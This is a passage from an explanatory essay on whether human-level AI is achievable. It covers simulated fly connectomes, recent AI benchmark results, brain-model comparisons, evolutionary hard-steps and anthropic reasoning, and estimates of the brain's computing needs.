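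That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because many of the 164 predictions came from a screen of 106 types of neuron, most of which don't move the proboscis. The model got 101 of the 106 right. Always guessing "no movement" would have got 92 right, but would have missed all 14 types that do move it. The model identified 10 of those, with only one false alarm. Excluding the screen, its accuracy was 84 percent. The model also correctly predicted a new result. Earlier work had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction, but they suppressed feeding both in the model and in real flies.

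The model failed where you would expect from its simplifications. It handled inhibitory neurons badly, because they can't quieten a network that is already silent. It was also wrong about a neuron that seems to work by releasing neuropeptides, the kind of signal that caused trouble in the worm.

### Uploaded flies and a digital sphinx

*We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, March 2026) announced that the company Eon Systems had used Shiu's model to control a simulated body, with "91% behavior accuracy". This appears to be the 91% figure above, which describes predictions about taste and grooming circuits, not how closely the simulated fly's walking resembles a real fly's.

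Two days later, Eon Systems published a more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain model selects from a few commands, such as "turn" or "groom", and separate controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs. The team set by hand how strongly each neuron affects each command. The fly's vision is "somewhat decorative", since it hardly influences what the fly does.

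Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington replied with a parody. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected the worm's nervous system to the fly's body and trained a network in between to turn the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. A good walk is therefore very weak evidence about a brain if trained software connects that brain to the legs. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, thinks any random network might work in Eon's setup. Philip Shiu, who now works for Eon, conceded that Eon had not made a full copy of a fly. One of the paper's reviewers complained, fairly, that Brunton's team hadn't tried a random network either. Another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have contributed to the walking.

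Training the connectome itself raises the same problem. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) kept the fly's wiring but let a learning procedure set the strength of every connection. The network learned sums such as 38 + 45, but this does not show that flies can add.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used no training. Their preprint, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, describes a model of 172,433 neurons that covers the nerve cord as well as the brain and keeps Shiu's settings unchanged. They compared it with a control network in which every neuron had the same number of connections, but to different partners.

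Before giving the model a body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know. To pass, a pathway had to do roughly what it does in the animal and fail to do so in the rewired network. Seven passed. One that failed was the giant fibre, a neuron that makes a fly jump away from danger. In the model, it could not activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron, because an electrical junction joins the two cells in real flies and the connectome records only chemical synapses. The pathway worked when they added a connection by hand to stand in for the junction. Steering failed because a fly turns partly by reducing activity on one side, and the silent network had no activity to reduce.

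They then put the model in a simulated body and had it search for the sources of smells among walls. It reached 95 percent of them, compared with 18 percent for the rewired network and about 7 percent for a random walk at the same speed. When they replayed the successful leg commands from a slightly different starting angle, with the senses disconnected, the fly reached 2 percent. So success depended on both the real wiring and continuous feedback from the senses, as van Gelder and the embodied-cognition researchers would expect, and a digital computer simulated both.

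The 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because a hand-written rule determines which side the smell is stronger on and turns the fly. The network mainly contributes a single number for how attractive the smell is. When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body, the region that produces this number, the fly stopped finding smells. When they typed in a suitable number, the fly found every source. The walking rhythm also comes from the body software.

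Minnick and colleagues also trained the model by weakening certain synapses whenever a simulated fly met a smell together with a punishment signal. All 20 flies then avoided a smell they had previously approached. In the unadjusted network, however, punishing the flies without the smell made them avoid it just as well. About 68 percent of the neurons that represent smells responded to any given smell, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly, and most of them stayed active when there was no smell. The flies learned to connect the smell with the punishment only after the team cut one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original strength.

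The simulated fly brain shows that wiring alone can produce some correct behaviour, and that each missing detail has identifiable effects. Simulating a human brain is still a very long way off. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, and only 104 of its neurons have been fully checked.

### Networks that copy no brain

Developers of the leading AI systems train large neural networks on text, images and practice problems, without using connectomes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (State of Brain Emulation Report, 2025) describes the networks' design as fundamentally different from a brain's. This approach, which aims to match natural intelligence without copying a brain, has progressed much further than brain emulation.

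ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) that the best AI system scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September using the standard software that the foundation gives every model, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). It scored 99.9 percent the same day with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's working notes, but only the 62.7 percent score is comparable with the earlier ones.

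FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the test, corrected the problems in June 2026 and cut their number from 50 to 43, but this explains at most a small part of the rise.

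The evaluation group METR uses tasks closer to ordinary work, mostly in software. It times skilled people on them, then finds a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, METR could say only that the figure was at least 16 hours. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that readings above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The tasks have clear instructions and a way to score the result, which a lot of office work lacks, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace someone for two working days.

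These results refute the general claim that digital machines can't perform difficult intellectual work. They also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that programs would keep failing on material absent from their training, since ARC-AGI-3 consists of such material and scores on it rose from almost zero to 62.7 percent in six months. They are much weaker evidence against Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's argument, because people decided in advance what would count as success in each test, so no machine had to adopt a goal of its own.

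High scores don't show that the machines work as brains do, any more than AlphaGo's win did.

### Comparing networks with brain recordings

Some researchers look for more direct evidence of a likeness by comparing a network's activity with a brain's. Typically, a person reads sentences in a scanner, and the researchers feed the same sentences to a language model. They fit a formula that predicts the scan from the numbers inside the model, then test it on sentences they didn't use for the fitting. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best language models could predict nearly all of the variation that wasn't noise in some sets of brain recordings. Models that guessed the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better.

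This result is striking because nobody designed these systems to resemble a brain, but it is easy to overinterpret. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart look alike, so if the held-back scans come from moments close to the ones used for fitting, a formula can predict them well from timing alone. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that, with data divided this way, a simple variable recording nearness in time predicted brain activity better than a language model did.

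Even a genuine match between a language model's activity and a reader's brain activity might arise only because both respond to the same sentence. Some of their activity will be correlated however differently they process it. Similarly, you can predict the position of a sundial's shadow from the hands of a clock because both follow the time of day, even though a clock contains nothing like a sundial.

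The fly's visual system allows a better comparison, because biologists know its wiring. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with 64 of its cell types, connected as in the fly, and trained it to detect motion in films by adjusting 734 unknown values. Although they didn't fit the network to any recordings of neurons, it predicted which kinds of movement many of the real cells respond to. This suggests that the wiring and the circuit's task largely determine what a cell does.

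It is less certain how much of the model's performance comes from its wiring. *FlyHack* (2026) compares the model with ordinary vision networks and warns that they also differ in several other ways, including how they were trained and whether signals can loop back. To separate these influences, researchers have to change one thing at a time. They can also interfere with part of a model and check whether the same interference has the same effect in the animal, as Shiu and colleagues did with the neurons for feeding. A language model's resemblance to the brain would be more convincing if it passed tests like that.

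### What people still do better

People need far less data than language models. A child has met fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or at least 360,000 times as much. The models learned 119 languages and subjects such as chemistry from that text, so the gap for any one skill must be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

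A person in a new job also keeps learning. A model whose weights stay fixed in use has to store whatever it learns during a task in its working notes. On ARC-AGI-3, changing how GPT-6 Astra handled its notes raised its score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, with no change to the model itself. Better software can apparently make up for fixed weights over a short task, but a puzzle that lasts an afternoon can't show whether it could do so over a year in the same job.

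The energy gap between brains and AI, often described as enormous, depends on whether one counts learning or use. A brain runs on about 20 watts. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which would run a brain for 43 seconds. A person's brain would use more than that on an answer that took ten minutes, though requests that set off hours of AI work use far more. People need much less energy than AI to learn, since a brain uses only about 3.2 megawatt-hours over 18 years. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), has a capacity of about 946 megawatts and would use that much energy in 12 seconds.

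Reliability lags well behind peak ability. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but 80 percent of the time only on tasks of 27 minutes or less. Later models have improved on both figures, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

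Poor judgement seems to be part of why AI agents fall short at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

Physical skill is probably furthest behind. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams trained software to do 50 household chores with a simulated robot, whose mistakes did no real damage. The organisers supplied about 200 human demonstrations of each chore. The winning entry, which Ilia Larchenko and colleagues described that December, scored 26 percent, including credit for chores it only partly finished. A newer system may well do better, but a person could do most of those chores after watching someone do them once.

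## Whether the evolution of intelligence shows that it is easy to produce

Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced people, who can learn household chores that robots still cannot do. Engineers might therefore hope to produce similar intelligence fairly soon. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued along these lines in 1976. He thought the existence of several kinds of intelligent animal should make us very confident of achieving intelligence ourselves "in short order". He compared the situation to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown long before anyone built an aeroplane that things heavier than air could fly.

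The comparison with evolution is better evidence that AI is possible than that it is close. Birds were as good evidence in 1500 as in 1900 that flight was possible. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 because they had a light petrol engine and had worked out how to control a wing, and nobody could have predicted from watching birds when those advances would come.

Chalmers gave a short version of the evolutionary argument in the same 2010 paper as his emulation argument:

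1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that evolution produced human intelligence, so the argument depends on the inference from what evolution did to what human engineers can do. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) split this inference into smaller claims in two ways.

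### Two versions of the evolutionary argument

The argument from problem difficulty uses evolution to judge how hard the problem is, and leaves open how engineers will solve it:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
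5. Therefore, engineers will produce human-level AI before too long.

"Hard" here refers to luck rather than time. Intelligence is not hard for evolution if most planets with life eventually produce it, even if they take billions of years. It is hard if workable designs are so rare that only, say, one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces it.

Shulman and Bostrom grant that engineers will probably solve a problem that isn't extremely difficult. They are warier of inferring from evolution's success that engineers will succeed too, because that inference relies on optimism about human ingenuity that needs separate support. Someone with enough of that optimism doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives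 fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of people doing so. He treats evolution's success as an upper limit on how difficult a problem is, which engineers may beat by more on some problems than on others. However, evolution's success doesn't set much of a limit if it depended on a fluke.

According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, programmers could produce human-level intelligence without understanding how it works. They would use genetic algorithms, an existing method that repeatedly copies candidate programs with random changes and keeps the best ones. The argument again depends on intelligence not being hard for evolution to produce. It also depends on computers soon being fast enough to carry out, on a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors went through. The computing required is enormous, though, and if evolution succeeded only by luck, programmers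 might have to simulate a vast number of planets before one produced anything intelligent.

Both versions therefore fail if intelligence is hard for evolution to produce.

### Brooks's argument from timing

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can perceive its surroundings and move about in them, because perception and movement took evolution much longer to produce. He noted that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while humans reached roughly their present form only 2.5 million years ago and began to write less than 5,000 years ago.

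AI has since developed roughly as he would have predicted, with systems that solve research-level mathematics problems but struggle with household chores. However, developers have had far more text to train on than recordings of robots doing chores, which could explain much of the gap.

The argument depends on the point from which we measure how long reasoning took to evolve. Fish could see, swim and chase prey hundreds of millions of years ago, and for nearly all of the time since then no animal reasoned as people do. If we count from those fish, reasoning took a very long time to evolve. Brooks could reply that fish lacked other things that reasoning depends on, such as hands or a complicated social life, but then he would need to show that evolving those things, rather than reasoning itself, took the time.

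The length of time that selection acts on an ability also isn't proportional to how hard that ability is to produce. Nearly every animal benefits from moving better, so selection keeps improving movement. If reasoning better would help few animals have more offspring, reasoning could appear late even if it were simple to produce.

### Why every civilisation finds that it evolved

Moravec and Brooks both reason from what happened on Earth, but nobody can do this on a planet where intelligence never evolved. The inhabitants of a planet where it did evolve will find that evolution produced them, whether this happens on most living planets or on only one in 10^1000. This is an observation selection effect. Similarly, everyone at a dinner for lottery winners has won the lottery, so we can't estimate the odds of winning from the guests.

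The same problem doesn't arise for most other products of evolution, as Shulman illustrates with echolocation. Bats and dolphins find their way by listening for echoes, but people could have evolved on a planet without such animals. Suppose you begin by thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 percent of planets with civilisations and that it exists on all of them. Learning that Earth has it makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. You can't draw the same kind of inference about intelligence, because every planet with a civilisation must have it.

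Our existence may still be some evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Philosophers disagree about whether it is, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a story about a coin.

### Ten people or a thousand

God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You have been told the rules, and you see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

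According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called your reference class. Here the class is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, the chance was only 10 in 1,000. So heads is now 100 times as likely as tails:

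P(heads) = 1/(1 + 1/100) = 100/101

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. Tails would create 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing the number multiplies the odds of heads by 100, as before. The two factors cancel, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

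The reasoning about the coin also applies to whether intelligence is hard to evolve. Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether that happens often or almost never. Our existence therefore supports neither view, and someone who is undecided needs other evidence to choose between them.

Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is not hard to evolve. If intelligence evolves on most living planets rather than one in 10^1000, there should be about 10^1000 times as many beings in our position, so someone who starts out undecided should come to consider the easy view about 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence made the hard view a trillion trillion times as likely as the easy one, a follower of SIA should still be willing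 to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't hard to evolve.

However, SIA favours a middling difficulty over the easiest possible evolution, because under SIA only observers who see what we see count. We appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and we have found no aliens. If intelligence usually evolved within a few million years, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. At a middling difficulty, intelligence evolves fairly reliably but usually takes a few billion years. SIA also favours the view that we see no aliens because civilisations rarely spread between stars, since that allows many of them to exist.

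Many people find SIA hard to accept because it also implies that we should be certain the universe contains infinitely many people like us if there is any chance at all that it does. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues add in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021) that someone who accepts SIA would struggle to reject a theory that every planet has an unimaginable number of copies of itself on "other planes".

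A different weakness of SSA is that its answers depend on the reference class. If the class contains only people who have discovered they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads goes back to 1/2. If the class for evolution included crows and octopuses as well as people, finding yourself to be a person would be some evidence that beings like people are common. There is no generally accepted rule for choosing the class.

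A forecaster who accepts SIA already has very strong support for the premise that intelligence isn't hard for evolution to produce, and needs no further evidence. That seems a lot to conclude from a disputed principle that makes the fossil record almost irrelevant. Anyone who doubts SIA needs evidence that would also count under SSA. The two main sources are other clever animals and the dates of the main events in our own evolutionary history.

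### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last ancestor we share with the octopus lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved a nervous system bigger for their body size than that of a fish or a reptile, along with good memory, visual signals and tool use. Crows, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 300 million years ago, make tools and hide food from thieves. A captive crow called Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists later saw wild crows of her species bending twigs, so she may have been less inventive than she seemed. Elephants split from our line about 100 million years ago, and according to one review they are comparable to the great apes.

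This is convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages. It avoids the selection effect because people could have evolved even if octopuses had not. If getting from a worm's nervous system to a tool-using animal took an extraordinary fluke, we should expect it to have happened once, among our own ancestors, and not several more times in other lineages.

Convergent evolution can't show that human intelligence was easy to evolve, but it rules out some of the ways it could have been hard. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent probability that intelligence was hard to evolve because it required a fluke, split equally among four stages when the fluke could have happened: before neurons, in the origin of neurons, between worms and crows, and between crows and people. If convergence rules out a fluke between worms and crows, the hard cases make up 30 of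 the remaining 90 percentage points, so the probability that intelligence was hard to evolve falls to 33 percent.

The separate evolution of large brains in several groups of animals may not show that intelligence evolves easily, because these animals all inherited traits from the same worm. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which makes them look easy to evolve, but all animals with eyes use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, and their common ancestor already had the genes for these. Some obscure feature of that ancestor's nervous system could likewise have made large brains possible later, and that feature might have been a fluke. Neurons themselves may have evolved only once, though some biologists think that comb jellies, a group of soft-bodied sea animals, evolved theirs separately.

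Crows and octopuses might also rely on methods that don't scale up to human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare such methods to a chess program, which beats people at chess but which nobody can easily extend to other tasks. If the animals' methods are limited in this way, the fact that they evolved easily doesn't show that human intelligence is easy to produce.

Shulman thinks the evidence from animals leaves three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor. That ancestor may, by luck, have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend. Or there may be a hard step between the intelligence of crows or chimpanzees and that of humans.

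The lack of a second species as intelligent as us doesn't necessarily mean that evolving intelligence involved a hard step. A species that dominates the planet tends to stop others from following it, and people have driven many large animals to extinction, possibly including our close relatives the Neanderthals. So most civilisations might be alone on their planet even if intelligence evolves easily. This explains why no other species reached our level after we did, but not why none reached it earlier, which is a question about timing.

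### Carter's argument and the hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed a coincidence. Evolution took four or five billion years to produce us, and the Sun will burn steadily for about ten billion years in total. These times differ by a factor of only about two, although the speed of evolution and the life of a star seem unrelated.

Carter considered how long evolution typically needs to produce intelligence. If it needs far less time than a star's lifetime, we should probably have appeared when Earth was young. If it needs about the same time, the match would be a remarkable coincidence, since the time evolution needs could have been almost anything. The remaining possibility is that it typically needs far longer. Almost every planet then runs out of time before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear after much of the available time has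 passed, as it did on Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence is very rare.

He suggested that evolution has to pass through a few hard steps, each with an expected wait longer than the planet's habitable life. Hanson (1998) developed the idea in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, using an analogy with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear about them only if they succeed. In one successful attempt, the locks might take 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. We could guess which two locks were easiest, but the other three took similar times, even though the hardest has an expected time a hundred times that of the easiest of the three. The times are similar because anyone who spent more than an hour on a lock would have failed, and we would not have heard about them.

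The mathematics is short. Suppose that a hard step has a small chance λ of happening in each unit of time, once the earlier steps have happened. Over a time t much shorter than the expected wait, the chance that it happens is about λt. For n steps that must come in a fixed order, the chance of finishing them all by time t is about:

P(finished by t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ/n!

The n! is there because only one of the possible orders will do. We can observe only a planet that finished within its habitable window, T, so we divide by the same expression with T in place of t:

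P(finished by t, given finished by T) ≈ (t/T)ⁿ

All the λs cancel, so we can infer something about the number of hard steps from the date at which a civilisation appears, but nothing about their difficulty.

Climate models now suggest that the brightening Sun will make Earth unfit for complex life in about 1.1 billion years, long before it burns out. We have used about 80 percent of the window in which intelligence could evolve here. If evolving intelligence takes n hard steps, 0.8ⁿ of the planets that succeed would finish as early as we did. That is 80 percent for one step, 41 percent for four, 21 percent for seven, and about 1 percent for twenty. There may well have been a few hard steps, but not hundreds. Carter originally proposed only one or two because he thought the window was ten billion years long.

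On average, the steps divide the window into equal parts, one before each step and one after the last. The remaining 1.1 billion years are about a fifth of the window, which suggests four steps.

The timing of the hard steps matters for AI because engineers don't have to reproduce early developments such as photosynthesis. If the last hard step happened recently, the model treats the others as randomly distributed over the previous 4.5 billion years. With seven steps in all, there is less than a 1 percent chance that any of the other six fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and about a 9 percent chance that any fell in the last 70 million years, roughly the age of the primates. The model therefore implies, with high confidence, that at most one hard step was recent. That step could still be an obstacle for AI, because the model doesn't limit how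 hard it was.

The model can also fail to detect some kinds of luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems appear quickly on most planets, but that the first design to appear takes over and usually can't develop into anything like a human brain. The few planets that got a good design would have been lucky, but their history would include no long delay as evidence of it.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend the model to include catastrophes that undo a step. A planet is then more likely to succeed if it gets through several steps quickly, before the next catastrophe, so hard steps can come in clusters. They suggest that the growth of complexity over the last 500 million years could include hard steps that earlier counts missed. Brains evolved largely in that period, so the simple model is weaker evidence that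 few hard steps occurred in our recent past.

### An estimate of how rare intelligence is

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked how long particular evolutionary transitions would typically take, rather than how many hard steps there were. Their fullest model includes four transitions: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence.

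They began by assuming almost nothing about the expected waits, each of which could lie anywhere from 10^−14 to 10^10 billion years, with equal probability for every factor of ten. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, allowing for the selection effect. The dates counted against very short expected waits, since a transition that took a billion years is unlikely to have had an expected wait of only a million. But the dates could not rule out very long expected waits, because a civilisation would find much the same dates however lucky it had been.

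With four transitions, the model gives a probability of more than 99.9 percent that a planet like Earth has less than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligence in time. The probability is about 89 percent that the chance is below 1 in 10^24, in which case we are probably alone in the observable universe.

Those figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Even without the fossil evidence, the model gave an 82 percent probability that the chance of intelligence is below 1 percent, because most planets fail if each of four waits could be almost any length. The starting probability that the chance is below 1 in 10^24 was about 29 percent, so the fossils made a large difference there. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They calculate that with three transitions, each expected wait would have to be capped at 40 billion years to give even a 10 percent probability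 that intelligence has a better than one in ten chance. They consider such a cap unreasonable, which seems fair for the origin of life, given how little anyone knows about it.

They also say that finding a second, independent origin of life would change their minds, because it would show that life isn't extraordinarily hard to start. Similarly, multicellular life has originated separately dozens of times, which shows that joining cells together isn't extraordinarily hard. Adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA) would reverse the result.

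Intelligent aliens could be rare without AI being difficult to build. A planet has to get through all four transitions to produce intelligence, so intelligence would be rare even if the origin of life were the only improbable one, and engineers don't need to repeat that step. The result would suggest that AI is difficult only if the evolution of brains were improbable, and the model can't show that it was.

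### Explaining the dates without luck

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), who work in Earth science and astronomy, dispute that there were any hard steps in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They think Carter was wrong to treat the history of life as independent of the history of the planet. For most of Earth's past, there was too little oxygen for most animals, including humans. If each new form of life appeared fairly quickly once the environment suited it, humans arrived late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for them, and luck had little to do with it.

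People who doubt that the supposed hard steps were improbable must also explain why they seem to have happened only once, since that is the main reason for calling them improbable. One possibility is that other attempts left no trace. Algae and plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long regarded this event as unique, until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would be able to tell.

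An easy event in evolution may also look unique because the first organisms to achieve it block those that follow, by taking the available food and space. The first success may even destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added oxygen, so life could hardly begin that way again.

Mills and colleagues claim only to have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it. Some evidence still supports the model: the five events that its supporters cite most often are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, as it predicts. In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson argues that roughly three to nine hard steps explain most of the facts reasonably well, or fewer if delays took up part of the time.

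Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two views. He keeps the hard steps but adds periods after some of them during which the next can't happen. Oxygen, for example, built up in the air only about half a billion years after photosynthesis began to produce it. If these delays add up to Δ, the expected date of the last of n steps is:

(nT + Δ)/(n + 1)

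If the window for intelligent life to evolve lasts 5.7 billion years, and people appeared about 4.6 billion years into it, they arrived 80 percent of the way through. Without delays, that is exactly the expected timing for four hard steps. With delays totaling 1.5 billion years, the expected arrival is at 4.3 billion years for two steps and 4.65 billion for three, so the best fit drops to two or three steps.

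Astronomers may eventually settle part of this question. If there are no hard steps, many planets with life should develop oxygen-rich air, which telescopes might detect. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a fluke, such planets should be very rare. Finding several would undermine one of the best candidates for a hard step, but it would provide little evidence about how hard it is for brains to evolve.

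### From other animals to people

Watson counts the appearance of people as one of his hard steps. He sees no fundamental reason why a species with technology couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. The environmental explanation is weakest here, because for much of that time there was enough oxygen for large, active animals, and many existed. Supporters of the hard-steps model agree with him that the appearance of people was a hard step. Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of hard steps, and only the origin of life and the origin of our species appear on all of them.

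Language is an obvious candidate for the improbable step. Some linguists think it depends on a single ability to combine two items into a unit and then that unit with others, which lets people build sentences inside sentences. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest this ability could have required a particular combination of genetic variants, none of them useful alone. If a trait needs 40 yes-or-no features to be right at once, and each is right half the time, a random combination has about one chance in a trillion of producing it. Other researchers think language evolved gradually, with each improvement useful, in which case no such fluke was necessary.

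A fluke of this sort could have occurred even though brains grew steadily before and after it. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how. One part of the brain might improve by ordinary selection while working alongside another part that does an important job badly, using a few rules of thumb. If a much better version of the second part then arises by chance, the first part can already use it, and ordinary selection continues from there.

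Mills and colleagues doubt that people are special enough to need an explanation like this. Crows use tools, wolves and apes follow another animal's gaze, and anthropologists have had trouble finding any single ability behind our technology that other animals lack completely. Mills and colleagues also suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our relatives, before our species took over. Neanderthals are weak evidence for a second origin, however, because they and we inherited large brains from the same ancestor. And even if we differ from other animals only in degree, that difference can still be hard to evolve if getting from a crow's level of intelligence to ours requires many changes that don't help until they are complete.

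Another possible explanation for the late arrival of human intelligence is that it is seldom worth having, however easy or hard it is to design. A human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest, and children take many years to grow up. Klotz (2026) points out in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years without anything like general intelligence, about 1,500 times as long as our species has existed. If selection rarely favoured greater intelligence, animals could have gone without it for 500 million years even though a few simple changes would have produced it. It would then be rare because most animals have little use for it, which wouldn't hold back engineers trying to produce it on purpose.

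## How much computing brains and evolution have done

Even if intelligence evolves fairly reliably, engineers may not have enough computing power to reproduce it. People have used biology to estimate both the computing speed needed to run a program that does what a brain does and the total computation needed to find such a program by repeating evolution's search. Their estimates differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, mainly because they disagree about which biological events to count.

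### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a convenient place to start because biologists know roughly what it does. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compared it with programs that do a similar job for robots. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such report, so matching the retina takes:

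10^6 fibres × 10 reports per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec reckoned that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it would need about 10^14 instructions per second. (At this level of precision, an instruction is as good as a FLOP.)

The result depends on the scaling method. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. With the counts in his 1998 chapter (100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain), that method would give only 10^12.

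Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He was estimating the computing power needed to match a brain using efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons, without simulating each neuron.

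The weakest input to Moravec's estimate is the 100 instructions, which may cover only part of what the retina does. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict when individual retinal cells fire. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates that some of these networks use 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. Even at 10^7, simulating the million cells whose fibres leave the retina would take 10^13 FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gives little weight to either number, since nobody knows how little computation a program could use to do everything the retina does, or how much the rest of the brain resembles the retina.

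### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith, who wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts, relies most on adding up the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms. He assumes that what happens inside a brain cell affects how well a person does a task only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the chemistry.

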